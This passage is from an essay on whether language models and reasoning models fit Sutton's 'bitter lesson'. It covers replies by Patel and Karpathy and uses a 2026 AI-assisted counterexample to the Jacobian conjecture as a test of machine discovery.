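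The lack of continual learning makes current models less useful, but it is a poor reason to exclude them from the bitter lesson. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol with fixed weights, and the speech recognition systems in Sutton's essay didn't need to learn from each caller to count as successes for learning.

### Pretraining as a starting point

In his written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) accepts the gap in continual learning and shares Ord's concern about how little a model learns from each long attempt, noting that animals learn far more from their surroundings. But he denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are rivals. He argues that pretraining allows reinforcement learning to get started, and that together they have produced Olympiad gold medals and working software. According to Web Directions' summary of the same title, he compares human text to a fossil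 fuel, which is limited but can power the move to something better.

The experiments on base models strongly support Patel here, since reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Sutton argued against calling pretraining a prior because a prior needs some way of finding out what is true. That argument doesn't work in mathematics, where the verifier provides such a way.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution. A foal can stand within an hour or so of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution gave it a nearly ready nervous system. Language models need a starting point too, and developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain on human text. The Next Web reports that Karpathy considers the resulting models more like ghosts distilled from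 human writing than like animals, and thinks that continuing to improve them is a legitimate path.

Pretraining resembles evolution in the role it plays, but not in how it works. Evolution selected animals by what happened to them, which is learning from consequences over a very long time, while pretraining copies what people wrote. Patel notes that evolution first produced creatures that learn by trial and error, some of which later became good at imitation, whereas language models imitate first and learn by trial and error afterwards. Nobody has shown that the order matters, but the analogy can't settle the question.

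Sutton accepts that agents can start with prior knowledge. He told Patel that one great advantage of digital minds is that people could copy an experienced agent and let the copy continue from there. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said more directly that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

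The disagreement is therefore partly about what will happen. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. The best evidence for him would be a system that learned without human text and overtook the ones that used it, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo. Silver has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to attempt this. One of its investors, Sequoia, describes the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) as a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

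### Whether Sutton has the last word

Reasoning models could confirm the claim in Sutton's essay even though he thinks language models are the wrong path. He is the authority on what he meant, but whether search and learning improve with computation is an empirical question that doesn't depend on his preference for one kind of learning.

It also isn't entirely clear what Sutton meant. If learning from human examples counted as support for his claim in speech recognition, it is hard to see why it should disqualify language models now. In his defense, he was already criticizing supervised learning in 2016, before ChatGPT existed. He seems to have held two views all along, that learning of any kind beats hand-built knowledge, and that learning from experience will eventually beat learning from people. Reasoning models can be evidence for the first view whether or not the second is right.

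He sometimes applies the first view to language models himself. When Patel asked what had surprised him most in AI, Sutton first mentioned how well neural networks handle language. He then recalled the old contest between general methods and systems built on human knowledge, and said that "learning and search have just won the day". Later he described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

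Sutton also has a stake in the outcome, since he was raising money for Oak Lab when he spoke in Shanghai. The companies that sell language models have a much larger stake on the other side. These interests don't make the arguments worse, but they are reasons to give experiments more weight than anyone's verdict.

### A discovery in algebra

The 2019 essay ends by calling for agents that "can discover like we can", a standard that doesn't depend on Sutton's opinion of language models. In 2026 AI models produced mathematical results that allow a fairly direct test of it, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is one of the easiest to explain.

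The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to move every point in a space to another point. For example, in two dimensions,

$$(x,\, y) \mapsto (x,\; y + x^2)$$

moves the point (2, 1) to (2, 5). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. Here it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which subtracts $x^2$ instead of adding it, undoes the change. The conjecture held that this always works: if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original one.

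By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. This only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse.

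Tao also judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A rough count shows why. A polynomial of degree five in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try, and hardly any would have a constant determinant. Something must have directed the model toward promising candidates, as AlphaGo Zero's network directed its tree search. That fits Sutton's pairing of search with learning, but it doesn't show how much of the direction came from the mathematics in the model's training data, from reinforcement learning or from the model's users.

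The result rules out the simplest version of the complaint about imitation. No text could have contained the counterexample, because nobody had found one. Silver and Sutton gave new theorems as their example of what human data can't supply. The model may have combined techniques it learned from human papers, but human mathematicians do that too.

Sutton could reply that this is a kind of discovery he already grants. The rules of algebra are fixed and known, checking a counterexample takes moments, and the question was already 87 years old. An infant exploring a room has none of these advantages, since it must find out how things behave and decide what is worth trying. The infant also remembers what it finds, whereas Fable's weights contain nothing new about the Jacobian conjecture unless Anthropic trains a model on the counterexample.
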